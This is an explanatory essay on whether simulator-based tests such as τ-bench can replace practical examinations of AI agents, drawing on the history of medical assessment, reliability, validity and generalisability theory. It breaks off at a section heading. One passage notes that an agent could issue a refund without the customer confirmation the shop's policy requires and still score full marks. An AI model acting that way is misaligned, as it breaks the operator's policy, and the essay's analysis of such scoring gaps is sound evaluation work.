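# Can Simulator-Based Tests Replace Practical Examinations of AI Agents?

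## What are practical examinations and simulator-based tests?

In a practical examination, such as a driving test, a candidate performs the task itself and people judge the performance. A simulator-based test replaces the real situation with a simulator, a controllable stand-in that responds to what the candidate does, as a flight simulator responds to a pilot. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a browser, a database or a command line. Developers of AI agents rely heavily on simulators, which are usually entirely software: an invented company's database, functions for reading and changing it, often a second language model playing the customer, and a program that calculates the score. The simulated setting in which the agent works is called its task environment.

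Whether simulator-based tests can replace practical examinations matters to anyone deciding if an agent is fit for a job. A retailer about to let an agent issue refunds, for example, wants to know how the agent will treat the retailer's own customers. Having people watch and grade the agent is slow and expensive, and two graders may disagree. A simulator can run hundreds of cases overnight and grade them all by the same rule. But the resulting score covers only simulated customers, and the retailer still has to work out what it implies about real ones.

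Medical educators have made a comparable choice about how to test candidates. *A history of assessment in medical education* (Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, 2020) describes how they worked towards more structured and standardised tests from the 1960s because many of them saw the existing ones as subjective, unreliable and biased. Much of the vocabulary for judging tests of AI agents comes from that effort.

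### A station and a long case

The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, is a circuit of short stations with standardised tasks and marking. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, uses the format in PLAB 2, an examination for doctors who qualified abroad. According to the GMC's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?*, candidates work through 16 scenarios of eight minutes each, and the circuit takes about three hours, including rest stations. Candidates read the instructions outside each room, go in, carry out the task and move on at a timer's signal.

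In the GMC's *A sample OSCE station*, the candidate plays a junior doctor in general practice. James Horton, aged 45, has telephoned about pain in his head, and the candidate is told nothing more beforehand. A role player who has studied a briefing on Horton's condition plays him. The candidate has to find out where the pain is, how long it lasts and what triggers it, ask about medication, injuries, alcohol and sleep, and draw out what is worrying him. To pass, the candidate must diagnose possible migraine and propose a sensible plan for managing it within the eight minutes allowed, while being fluent and professional. An examiner marks the candidate on gathering information, clinical management and dealing with people.

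That examiner says little. The GMC tells candidates that examiners are there to observe and mark, although they will interrupt someone who is about to cause a patient pain. *What commitment do we ask for?*, which the GMC wrote for examiners, says each examiner usually marks the same station all day, with one circuit of candidates in the morning and another in the afternoon. Everyone who speaks to Horton by phone therefore faces much the same test. Medical educators use the term standardised patient for a person trained to portray the same patient in the same way to every candidate.

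The long case is an older and much less structured examination. Medical schools have used it for more than 150 years, according to *Perceived educational impact of the medical student long case*, a 2020 qualitative study. Traditionally, a student spends about an hour alone with a real patient, then presents the findings to examiners and answers their questions.

The Royal Australasian College of Physicians (RACP) still examines its trainees this way. Its 2026 examination in adult medicine contains two long cases and four short ones. In a long case, the candidate has 60 minutes with the patient, 10 minutes to prepare and 25 minutes of discussion with at least two examiners. The examiners have already taken the patient's history and done the physical examination themselves, without the hospital notes, so they know what the patient can tell a stranger and which signs a careful doctor can find.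 The discussion is unscripted and can turn to which of the patient's problems needs treatment first, or what the illness has done to the family. The examiners then grade the candidate against written descriptions of six levels of performance. The college trains and calibrates them to limit the effect of harsh and lenient markers.

Horton is a fictional patient whose condition was chosen by the organisers. The patient in a long case is really ill, and candidates at different hospitals see different patients. The OSCE examiner watches the consultation, whereas long-case examiners traditionally hear a report of it and have to infer how the hour went.

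An OSCE station fits both definitions above. It is a simulator because the role player is a controllable stand-in who responds to the candidate, and it is a practical examination because a person judges the result. The choice of whom the candidate deals with is separate from the choice of who or what awards the mark. Medicine replaced the real patient in the OSCE but kept the human examiner, whereas most simulator-based tests of AI agents replace both.

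### A retail task in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known tests of this kind. This benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, puts the agent in the role of a customer-service worker for an online shop or an airline. The shop version has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent receives a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database.

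In one of them, a simulated user (a language model) plays a customer named Mei Davis. It receives a private instruction that sets out her identity and wishes. Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She must make the return and exchange requests together. If the shop can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

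The agent sees none of this. It has to learn what Davis wants from the conversation and what she bought by calling its tools, because it cannot look at the database directly. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The shop's policy allows either one return or one exchange on a delivered order, so Davis cannot have both.

A successful run goes roughly like this. Davis makes her two requests. The agent finds her account and the order, sees that the bottle cost 54.04, looks up the cheapest bed and chair, and calculates that exchanging hers for those would save 41.64. It explains that the policy permits only one of the two requests and gives her both amounts. Davis chooses the return because she is instructed to prefer the larger saving. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the return tool with the order number, item number and credit card identifier. The simulated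 user sends a stop signal and the episode ends.

A program then makes two checks. It compares the final state of the database with the state that the task's designers specified, in which the only change is the return of the bottle. It also searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores one if both checks succeed and zero otherwise. It would fail if it exchanged the furniture, or if it returned the bottle without mentioning 41.64. Its tone and the number of times it looked something up don't affect the score. Yao and colleagues can therefore let each conversation take its own course and still apply the same standard to all of them.

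The method works only if each task has a single correct ending, and ensuring this took a lot of human work. If an instruction didn't state how the customer wanted to pay, two equally good conversations could leave the database in different states. The designers therefore drafted instructions, then repeatedly ran an agent on them, read the transcripts and tightened the wording. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those on which the agent rarely or never succeeded. People therefore exercised their judgement before the examination instead of after it. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten make the same observation about multiple-choice papers in medicine, where someone has to decide what to include, how to word it and where to set the pass mark before a machine can score any answers.

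According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* entry, a 2025 successor to the test added a telecommunications setting in which the simulated user can also operate tools, and in March 2026 the maintainers released a version with corrected tasks and marked the original code as outdated. Mei Davis's task comes from the original test.

### Practical examinations for AI agents

Humans can also judge an AI agent's performance. The method closest to the OSCE is a consultation with an actor, which Google's researchers used to examine AMIE, a medical dialogue system. In expert grading, the agent produces a piece of work, such as a contract or a program, and specialists read the result. Like the examiners in a long case, they assess what the candidate hands over and may know little about how the candidate produced it. In a supervised trial, the agent handles real cases in a real workplace while an employee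 checks its actions and can overrule them. This method is the closest to the job, but it gives the organisers the least control because they cannot arrange for two agents to receive the same customers on the same day.

Some tests mix the two approaches, for example by combining human customers with automated scoring. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in τ-bench. Each participant read the instructions for four retail tasks and typed to the agent in a chat window. The usual τ-bench program then computed the scores.

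| Test | Whom the candidate deals with | Who or what scores |
|---|---|---|
| Long case | A real patient | At least two physicians |
| OSCE station | A role player with a briefing | A physician |
| Supervised workplace trial | Real customers, patients or colleagues | Supervisors |
| Study by Seshadri and colleagues | Recruited people with written instructions | Software |
| τ-bench | A language model with written instructions | Software |

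The idea of giving AI systems something like an OSCE dates back to at least September 2023, when *Large Language Models as Agents in the Clinic* (Miao, Mehandru et al., 2023) called for "Artificial-intelligence Structured Clinical Examinations", or AI-SCI. By then, GPT-4 had scored 86% on questions from the United States medical licensing examination, and one Californian health system was connecting the model to its patient messaging. Miao and colleagues argued that written exams could not capture what such a system does when it talks with patients and influences decisions. They wanted clinicians, computer scientists and medical informatics specialists to write the new examinations together, using difficult simulated scenarios or real clinical tasks.

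The proposed simulator is an agent-based model, which epidemiologists and economists use to study how many independent actors behave together. Language models would play the patients and physicians, and fixed rules would represent the clinic's routine. Researchers could run the simulation many times, vary how the patients express themselves, and look at the spread of outcomes. For instance, they might discover, before involving any real patients, that the system gives poorer answers to people who write in a second language. They could also remove one participant to see how much that role contributed.

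The precedent came from self-driving cars. Waymo, the autonomous-driving company, tests its software in two simulated worlds, Carcraft and Simulation City, and Miao and colleagues pointed to the use of simulated drivers and pedestrians to find critical situations. This is a reasonable argument for building clinical simulators, but it is weak evidence that one could replace an examination involving people, because the paper reports no experiment and gives no figures on how well Waymo's simulated driving matched driving on roads. The simulators also have different requirements, since a simulated pedestrian has to move plausibly, while a simulated patient has to forget things, misunderstand questions and keep quiet about embarrassing symptoms as real patients do.

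The OSCE falls between a multiple-choice paper and the long case. Miao and colleagues present it as a step away from standardised papers that test shallow reasoning, which is true in comparison with a multiple-choice paper. But it is more standardised than the long case, with a fictional patient and a time limit. A simulated clinic would also fall in the middle, more lifelike than a question paper but less so than a supervised trial on a ward.

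### Reliability, validity and the word "reproducible"

Reliability is how much scores or rankings would stay the same if someone repeated the test under other acceptable conditions. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten give items, cases and examiners as the typical conditions. For example, reliability depends on whether a candidate who did well with James Horton's headache would do as well with a caller who has stomach pain, and whether another examiner would have given the same mark.

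Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. A reliable test can still support no useful conclusion. For example, a program that counted spelling mistakes in agents' messages would rank the agents consistently, but its scores would be no evidence that a shop could trust any of them with refunds. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten warn that realism does not guarantee validity either. An hour with a real patient is about as realistic as an examination can be, but the mark may still depend on which patient the candidate happened to get.

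In research on agents, "reliability" can also describe the agent rather than the test. Yao and colleagues call an agent reliable if it succeeds every time, and they measure this with pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. (The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of them does.) A reliable test of an erratic agent would show that the agent is erratic each time the test was run.

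"Reproducible" causes more confusion, because it can refer to the environment, to the score or to the conclusion.

An environment is reproducible if it resets identically. *T1-Bench* (2026), an automated test of customer-service agents across several industries, bases its claim to reproducible evaluation on deterministic datasets and executable tools, so the same request to the same data always returns the same answer. The τ-bench database also resets before each attempt, restoring Mei Davis's order to its original state, including the price of the bottle. A hospital can't reset a patient this way, because the patient may tire during the day or go home before the next attempt.

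An agent's score can vary between runs even when the database is reset to the same state each time. The simulated user in τ-bench is a language model that chooses its words partly at random, so Davis may phrase her request differently each time, and the agent's replies vary for the same reason. One run may end with the correct return and the next with a sum left out. Yao and colleagues wanted this variation because a customer-service agent should be able to handle different phrasings of the same request. How much the score varies has to be measured, because it can't be predicted from the database.

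A conclusion may fail under other conditions even when the score repeats perfectly. Suppose that one agent beats another on the 115 retail tasks in ten runs out of ten. It might not win on 115 new retail tasks, with a different simulated user, or inside a different scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps its history and carries out its actions. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the same agent's success rate on the retail tasks shifted by several percentage points.

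Software can easily reset a test to exactly the same starting state, which is an advantage over any examination that involves people. This helps researchers rerun the exact case that produced a failure and trace its cause. However, a developer who calls a benchmark reproducible only because it resets identically has not shown that the agent's score will repeat or that the buyer's conclusion will hold.

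### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, developed a way to examine such conclusions one step at a time, and explained it in detail in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). *Validation of educational assessments*, a 2016 primer on validating simulation-based and other tests, describes the steps as a chain of inferences, any of which could be wrong. An observer scores someone's performance on a task. The combined scores are taken to show how the person performs in test conditions, which is taken to show how they perform in real life, and a decision is based on that.

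The first link, scoring, leads from the performance to the score. In τ-bench, an agent could return Mei Davis's water bottle without asking her to confirm. This would break the shop's policy, and an examiner reading the conversation might well notice, but the agent would still receive full marks because the final database would be correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the scoring.

Generalisation is the inference from a test score to performance on similar tests. *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback*, a 2025 paper on simulation-based assessment, describes it as the degree to which the chosen stations represent the "universe" of possible ones. τ-bench could have included thousands of other retail tasks, with other customers, products and awkward combinations of requests. Anyone who treats a score on its 115 retail tasks as a measure of skill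 at such tasks in general assumes that the 115 are a fair sample.

The next step is extrapolation from tests to real work. Davis, the simulated customer, knows exactly what she wants and stays in the conversation until the end. A real customer may have the wrong order number, change her mind halfway, or give up and telephone the shop. An agent could handle every simulated customer its developers can invent and still do badly with real ones, and testing it on more simulated customers of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

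The last inference, which Kane's followers call implications, goes from expected performance in real work to a decision. Suppose the other inferences hold and an agent will handle nine in ten requests correctly. A shop might reasonably let it process returns, since staff can reverse a mistaken refund the next day. A clinic whose agent handled calls about chest pain equally well would keep a nurse on the line. The decision also depends on how often human staff make mistakes and on who bears the consequences when the agent does.

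*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, advises testers to collect evidence for all four inferences and to concentrate on the most doubtful assumptions, which depend on the test's purpose. They also depend on the kind of test. The long case requires less extrapolation because the candidate has just assessed a real patient typical of those on hospital wards. The doubts there concern the examiners' marks and whether performance with two patients represents performance with others. τ-bench applies one scoring rule consistently to 115 tasks, and the greater doubt is whether a language model told to be sad and brief behaves enough like a customer.

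## Why did medicine move from bedside examinations to simulated patients?

Reformers founded the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) in 1915 to create an examination that every American state would accept for a medical licence. The first examination, held in Washington in October 1916, lasted six days. *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021) describes the bedside part. Each candidate saw three hospital patients, one long case and two short ones, with illnesses such as typhoid, tuberculosis, diabetes and asthma. The candidate had 80 minutes to examine the long-case patient, wrote up the history and findings, named the laboratory tests needed and then answered examiners' questions about the diagnosis. The short cases took 20 minutes each and tested only the physical examination. In another part of the examination,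 candidates sewed up a length of dog intestine, and the examiners tested the seam with water under pressure.

A few states had tried bedside tests earlier. Minnesota introduced one in 1908–1909, when only Massachusetts and Ohio had anything similar, according to *'Practical Examinations'*, a history of licensing in the state. Complaints about subjective examiners are older. *The Route to the USMLE* (2014), a history of licensing tests, describes a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1889. The attorney Marmaduke Dent argued that West Virginia's examiners had no objective criteria and could not have applied any consistently, because every candidate sat a different examination. The court upheld the licensing law.

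The NBME's examination was expensive to run. Charitable foundations kept the fee at $5 until their money ran out, and the NBME then raised it to $80. Only 701 people earned its diploma in the first ten years. In 1922 the NBME adopted a three-part examination, with two written parts followed by a bedside oral exam. In 1954, after a three-year study, it replaced the essays in the written parts with multiple-choice questions, according to its own history.

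*The Route to the USMLE* describes an experiment that helps to explain the appeal of multiple choice. Candidates wrote two half-hour essays and answered 40 multiple-choice questions on verbal ability. Their multiple-choice scores correlated more strongly with either essay mark than the two essay marks did with each other, so the machine-scored test was a better predictor of a candidate's next essay mark than another essay would have been.

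Researchers then found a similar weakness in the bedside examination. Tsichlis and colleagues report that, by the late 1950s, studies had shown that results correlated more with the examiner than with the candidate. They give no figures, but such a licensing test is hard to defend, since a candidate could pass or fail because of which examiner they were assigned. The NBME dropped the bedside examination in 1961 according to its own 2002 report, *An Evaluation of Clinical Skills in the United States Medical Licensing Examination*, or in 1964 according to Tsichlis and colleagues. For about 40 years afterwards, American medical students could qualify for a licence without any examination of their bedside skills.

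Carmody, who co-wrote the 2021 history, argues that the real motive was money. In *Step 2 CS, Part One* (2019), a post on his blog The Sheriff of Sodium, he writes that the NBME abandoned clinical testing for the business advantages of multiple-choice tests, which were portable and could be marked by machine. The dates fit this only loosely, because the bedside examination continued for at least seven years after the essays ended, and the findings about examiners came in between. Rising costs did contribute to the end of the bedside examination, but the cheaper test was also more consistent, so it is hard to tell whether cost or consistency mattered more.

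### The same patient for every candidate

A multiple-choice paper can't show whether a doctor can examine a patient, so other educators tried to make the clinical examination itself more consistent. Much of their criticism concerned the long case. Gleeson (1997), in *Assessment of clinical competence using the Objective Structured Long Examination Record (OSLER)*, uses a phrase from 1974, "luck of the draw", to describe an examination in which different examiners test different candidates on different patients. One candidate might meet a lucid patient with a single illness, while the next meets a confused patient with four.

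Gleeson also objected that no examiner watched the student's hour with the patient, so a student who bullied answers out of the patient could score as well as one who listened.

Howard Barrows, an American neurologist, had already developed a remedy for both problems. In 1964 he and Stephen Abrahamson described the "programmed patient". *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training* credits them with the first known effective use of a simulated patient, to assess students' neurological examinations. Barrows coached healthy people to present the symptoms and signs of a real patient, and later programmes also coached recovered patients. A coached patient can give every candidate the same history and report afterwards what each candidate did.

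*Assessment methods in medical education* (Norcini and McKinley, 2007) explains how encounters with standardised patients are scored. Experts write a checklist for each case, with items such as whether the candidate listened to the heart or asked about smoking. Physicians or other health professionals usually mark the candidate's written notes, because judging whether a diagnosis was plausible takes expertise. Standardised patients therefore reduced the differences between patients but still required human markers, whose strictness drifts over time. The examinations are also expensive to develop and maintain.

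Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee published the OSCE in 1975. Gleeson, who had written about the format with Harden in 1979, thought it deserved its success because examiners could at last watch candidates take a history. But he thought it was a poor test of a whole consultation, even though it tested the parts well. A doctor in practice has to take one patient from the first complaint through examination and tests to treatment, and the OSCE splits that work into a circuit of separate tasks.

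Gleeson proposed keeping real patients and improving the marking. In his scheme, examiners grade every long case on the same ten items, watch three minutes of the candidate's history-taking, and rate the patient as standard (one problem), difficult (two or three) or very difficult (more than three). The scheme takes differences between patients into account, whereas Barrows had tried to eliminate them. Most of the history-taking still goes unobserved, because Gleeson considered it too expensive to have examiners sit through the full hour.

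Simulated patients replaced real ones more directly in Halle, Germany, in 2020, when the pandemic made it unsafe to use real patients in the final state examination. Fritsche, Siol and colleagues (2020), in *Use of simulation patients in the third section of the medical examination*, report that examiners and candidates found the standardised cases consistent and fair, and that about 90% of the examiners could imagine using simulated patients again. These opinions don't show whether the same candidates would have passed with real patients.

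### Written cases and mannequins

Actors can't go into cardiac arrest or let a candidate put a tube down their throats, and a 15-minute encounter can't show how a doctor manages an illness over several weeks. Test designers tried to cover long illnesses with paper exercises called patient management problems. The candidate read the opening of a case, chose actions from a printed list, uncovered the result of each and decided what to do next. The American Board of Internal Medicine used these problems in its certifying examinations in the early 1980s, but Norcini (1985) noted that a candidate's performance on one problem was typically a poor predictor of performance on another.

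For emergencies, educators turned to computer-controlled mannequins, which can simulate breathing, heart rhythms and cardiac arrest. Norcini and McKinley describe a 2002 study in which 64 medical students and trainees treated a mannequin with an acute, life-threatening condition. They had five minutes and a nurse to help them, and they could order laboratory tests and start treatment. Four experts scored the performances, both with a checklist written for the case and with an overall rating. The experts agreed more closely on the checklists, but both kinds of score were consistent enough that the researchers suggested using fewer raters.

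In a later study with the same simulator, trainees outscored students. This is weak evidence of validity, because a test can separate beginners from experienced doctors without separating safe doctors from dangerous ones. Mannequins were also expensive and needed space and staff. Norcini and McKinley warn that designers of simulations are tempted to recreate tasks in such elaborate detail that there is time for only a few.

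### How a CCS case works

The computer-based case simulation (CCS) lets a candidate manage a patient on a screen. It is part of Step 3, the last stage of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). USMLE's *Inside Step 3 CCS*, a video for candidates, shows one full case.

The case opens at 11 on a Monday morning in a doctor's office. The software displays a short introduction, the patient's vital signs and her history. The candidate can't question her, so the case writers have to supply all the relevant information. (Norcini and McKinley (2007), however, list asking questions among the candidate's options.) To examine her, the candidate selects parts of the body, such as the skin, chest and limbs, and reads the findings.

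Next, the candidate types orders for tests and treatments, and has to think of them without the list of options that a multiple-choice question provides. The database holds thousands of orders, many with similar names, and the candidate has to confirm each choice. In the video, the doctor orders blood tests and an arthrocentesis, which draws fluid from a joint.

These orders stay pending until the candidate moves the clock forward. Real time is the minutes the candidate has for the case, and simulated time is the hours, days or weeks that pass for the patient. Each result arrives at its own simulated time. After reading the results, the candidate sends the woman home and arranges to see her on day five.

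Before the appointment, the doctor gets a message that she feels worse. He brings her back, examines her joints again and orders a knee X-ray and a blood test for rheumatoid factor. He concludes that she has rheumatoid arthritis and orders ibuprofen and methotrexate. He has to name the drugs and say how she should take them, but the software sets the doses. He advances the clock again and gets two messages that she is improving. In the last two minutes of real time, candidates can still add orders but can't advance the clock to see the results. The doctor asks for a rheumatology consultation and closes the case, 17 simulated days after it began.

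### How the software scores a case

Each τ-bench task has one specified correct final state. A single correct final state would not work well for a CCS case, because two doctors may order different tests in a different sequence and both treat the patient well. The NBME's researchers used expert ratings as their standard instead. According to Norcini and McKinley, expert clinicians rated what a small number of candidates had done in a case. The researchers derived a regression formula from those ratings and used it to score the much larger group of candidates whom no expert had rated.

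A regression formula of the simplest kind is a weighted sum:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x stands for something the candidate did, and each b is the weight given to it. In the arthritis case, x₁ might be 1 if the candidate ordered the joint fluid test and 0 if not, while x₂ might count the risky procedures that the patient didn't need. The standard method picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the formula's predictions and the experts' ratings. As an invented example, if b₀ is 3, b₁ is 2 and b₂ is −1.5, a candidate who ordered the test and one needless, risky procedure would score 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5.

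The score depends on human judgement even though no examiner reads that candidate's work. Clinicians decided what was wrong with the patient and how she would respond to treatment, and researchers decided which actions to count. Experts' ratings determined the weights, so any prejudice the experts shared about a treatment could affect the score of every later candidate who ordered it. Someone also has to choose the pass mark. The formula is least trustworthy when a candidate does something sensible that nobody in the rated sample tried.

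Norcini and McKinley cite a 2002 study that found such formulas acceptable for scoring the cases. A formula that reproduces the ratings well can replace experts who read a list of a candidate's orders. But those experts might have rated the candidate differently after watching them with a patient, because the list doesn't show how the candidate speaks to people or examines them.

### The overlap with multiple-choice scores

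The 2002 study also compared candidates' CCS scores with their scores on the multiple-choice part of the examination. The two sets of scores shared about half their variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5). Norcini and McKinley report this as support for using CCS as another indicator of clinical competence.

Some of the other half may be measurement error rather than clinical skill that multiple-choice questions miss. If two tests measured the same ability and their errors were unrelated, the variance they shared would equal the product of their reliabilities. Suppose the multiple-choice paper had a reliability of 0.9 and CCS had one of 0.6. Their scores would share only 54% of their variance even if CCS measured nothing new. If both reliabilities were 0.9, they would share 81%, so an observed overlap of half would leave much more room for a separate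 skill. Researchers can correct for measurement error, but Norcini and McKinley don't say whether the figure of one half was corrected.

Even a real and repeatable difference between the two scores may not reflect clinical skill, since some candidates may be more familiar with the software. Norcini and McKinley themselves say it is unclear what simulations of this type add to traditional written tests. To find out, researchers would need evidence from outside the examination, such as which doctors regulators later discipline.

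### What CCS replaced

The NBME had given up the bedside examination decades before CCS joined the multiple-choice questions in Step 3, so CCS did not replace that examination. From 2004 to 2020, the licensing sequence also included a test with standardised patients, Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS). The multiple-choice questions, CCS and Step 2 CS covered different parts of a doctor's work.

| Part of the work | Bedside examination of 1916 | Step 2 CS | CCS |
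|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | From a real patient | From a standardised patient | The software supplies it |
| Physical examination | On a real patient | On a standardised patient | The candidate selects body parts and reads the findings |
| Tests and treatment | The candidate names tests and answers questions | The candidate writes a diagnosis and a plan for further tests | The candidate orders both and follows the results over time |
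| Scoring | Examiners | Standardised patients and physicians | A formula fitted to expert ratings |

CCS has advantages in the third row. Norcini and McKinley point out that a patient on a screen can be more acutely ill than an actor can pretend to be, that the candidate can take many more kinds of action, and that the illness can develop over a much longer period. A high score is therefore evidence about the doctor's decisions on tests and treatment, but not evidence that the doctor can feel an enlarged liver or calm a frightened patient.

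Bedside skills returned to American examinations because of foreign graduates. By the end of the 1970s, they made up a fifth of the doctors in residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Programme directors complained that some had passed the written exams but could barely interview or examine a patient. The Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates (ECFMG), which certifies them for training, developed an examination with standardised patients. In its pilot study, 32% of foreign graduates scored more than two standard deviations below the American average, though other studies at the time found no difference between the groups. The ECFMG made the examination compulsory in 1998.

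The NBME wanted a similar test for everyone, and its 2002 report drew on evidence from Canada, where candidates had to pass a written examination and then a 14-station OSCE. More than 4% of those who passed the written part had still not passed the OSCE after several attempts. This is good evidence that passing a written examination doesn't guarantee adequate performance with a standardised patient. The NBME expected Step 2 CS to keep 160 to 300 people in each year's American cohort out of the profession, about as many as its tests of knowledge did.

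Candidates in Step 2 CS saw 12 standardised patients. According to *Making the grade*, the patients completed the checklists on history-taking, physical examination and communication, and rated the candidate's spoken English. Trained physicians marked the written notes. Candidates had to pass all three components (the clinical encounter, communication and English) in the same sitting.

### The end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

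Many students disliked the test from the start. The fee was $975 at first, and by 2020 it had risen to $1,300 for American graduates and $1,600 for foreign ones. Most candidates also had to travel, because only five cities had test centres. So few Americans failed repeatedly that, by one estimate, identifying each of them cost over $1.1 million. A petition to end the test attracted more than 16,000 signatures in 2016.

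Carmody suspected a financial motive here too. Original plans had placed the test in medical schools, and he found little explanation for the switch to a few centres. He also noted that the number of foreign graduates taking Step 1, an important source of the NBME's income, had fallen from 33,597 in 1995 to 9,844 in 1999, after the ECFMG introduced its own skills test. But the NBME explained the switch in its 2002 report. It estimated that the test would cost about $950 per candidate at fixed centres and $1,600 to $2,000 at medical schools, and it expected problems with security and standardisation at the schools. The licensing programme had adopted a plan for a skills test in 1995, before the income fell, so lost revenue may have hastened the test but can't have been the origin of the idea.

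Another criticism was that Step 2 CS had become largely an English test. After its suspension, the ECFMG required foreign graduates to take the Occupational English Test, and its president said that pass rates were in the same range as those for Step 2 CS. Tsichlis and colleagues take this as a sign that Step 2 CS had mainly measured spoken English. This is weak evidence, because different people could fail each test even if the pass rates were the same.

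The organisers suspended Step 2 CS in spring 2020 because of the pandemic and planned to bring back a modified version, possibly online, but they ended the test permanently on 26 January 2021. *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative* quotes their stated reason as "the rapidly evolving medical education, practice and technology landscapes". Tsichlis and colleagues attribute the decision to the pandemic, which explains the suspension better than the permanent end. Neither explanation is based on a finding that CCS, or any other simulator, measured the same skills. The organisers of the equivalent test for osteopathic physicians, who hold a separate American medical degree with full rights to practise, discontinued it soon afterwards.

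Opponents of the decision feared the loss of a national standard. *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative* concedes that most complaints about cost and convenience were legitimate, but argues that the tests had made schools and students take clinical skills seriously. Without the tests, teachers have to judge those skills. *Faculty and the Observation of Trainees' Clinical Skills* (2004) argued that simulation could not and should not replace teachers who watch trainees with real patients, but admitted that teachers had significant deficiencies as observers.

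American medical schools have since had to assess these skills without a national examination, and some in Florida have formed a consortium to do it jointly. *Assessment Briefs* (2024) reports that deans of osteopathic colleges attest to each candidate's clinical skills. The osteopathic board was piloting an OSCE at eight colleges that year. The colleges provided the rooms and standardised patients, and the board wrote the cases and scored the results centrally.

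Other countries still require candidates to perform in front of examiners, as in PLAB 2 and the RACP's long cases. South Korea has kept a clinical skills examination for its medical licence, and Lee (2022) reports in *Presidential address* that it added one for dentists in 2021. That year it also cut the medical examination's stations on manual procedures from six to one, to focus on how candidates deal with patients' presenting problems.

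## Was subjectivity the main reason scores could not be reproduced?

Reformers blamed examiners' personal opinions for the inconsistency of bedside examinations. Later research suggests that the main cause was that each candidate saw too few patients. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten conclude that poor sampling harms reliability more than subjectivity does. If they are right, an examining body could have a computer do all its marking and still pass people who would have failed on different cases. Examiners' opinions do matter a great deal when different candidates face different examiners, which is common.

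### Case specificity

Patient management problems are paper exercises that are marked without relying on an examiner's opinion. In the American Board of Internal Medicine's version, a committee sorted every possible action into one of six categories. An essential action typically earned 10 points, an unnecessary but harmless one lost 2, and an unnecessary and dangerous one lost 12. Two candidates who chose the same actions therefore got the same score, no matter who added up the points.

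In *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*, Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985) analysed the board's examinations from 1980 to 1982, which 7,000 to 8,000 doctors took each year. Four hours of patient management problems had a reliability of 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for four hours of multiple-choice questions. Neither format involved an examiner, but in an hour the average candidate could finish about 30 multiple-choice questions of the main types and fewer than three patient management problems. Adding several hours of these problems to the multiple-choice questions did not make the overall result more reliable. The problems also measured little that the questions missed, since the two sets of scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.93 after correction for measurement error.

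The small number of problems matters because of case specificity, the finding that performance on one case poorly predicts performance on another. *The assessment of professional competence* (Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) traces the finding to research on patient management problems, where it held even for two cases from the same field of medicine. It surprised educators, who had thought of clinical problem-solving as a stable trait, much like intelligence, that would show in any case. Researchers later found the same pattern in practically every kind of medical examination. In the OSCE, it was the largest source of unreliability.

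### Separating the sources of error

Generalisability theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating how much each source of error contributes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for a test in which every candidate takes the same cases and the same examiners mark every performance. In words, it is:

G = V(candidate) / [V(candidate) + V(candidate × case)/n + V(candidate × examiner)/m + V(residual)/(n × m)]

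G is the generalisability coefficient, the share of score variance that reflects lasting differences between candidates. It runs from 0 to 1. Each V is a variance, n is the number of cases and m is the number of examiners.

- V(candidate) measures how much candidates would differ in their average scores if they could take every acceptable case with every acceptable examiner.
- V(candidate × case) measures how much candidates' standing relative to one another changes from case to case. This is case specificity.
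- V(candidate × examiner) measures how much examiners differ over particular candidates. One examiner may like a brisk manner that another finds rude.
- V(residual) covers everything else, such as a candidate's momentary lapse or an examiner's slip in marking one performance.

As an invented example, suppose that the four variances are 10, 40, 2 and 20.

| Test | Calculation | G |
|---|---|---|
| One case, one examiner | 10 / (10 + 40 + 2 + 20) | 0.14 |
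| One case, with all examiner and residual error removed | 10 / (10 + 40) | 0.20 |
| Ten cases, one examiner | 10 / (10 + 4 + 2 + 2) | 0.56 |

Marking a single case perfectly would raise the coefficient only from 0.14 to 0.20, because the candidate might still have met a patient who suited them unusually well or badly. Adding nine more cases, with the same imperfect examiner, would raise it to 0.56. The size of the difference depends on the invented figures, and better marking would help more if the candidate-by-case variance were smaller.

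The example also shows why it helps to change examiners between cases. A candidate would need 120 cases to reach 0.80 with one examiner throughout, but only 25 with a new examiner for each case, because adding cases doesn't average out a single examiner's likes and dislikes. An OSCE works this way, with a different examiner at each station.

For AI agents, tasks take the place of cases, and researchers can analyse a leaderboard with the same formula. τ-bench has no examiners who could disagree, but an agent may still be good at Mei Davis's return and bad at another customer's. Running her task 40 times would average out the random variation between conversations, but not the variation between tasks. A simulator's more useful feature for reliability may be that it makes additional tasks easy to run.

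### A test of heart tracings

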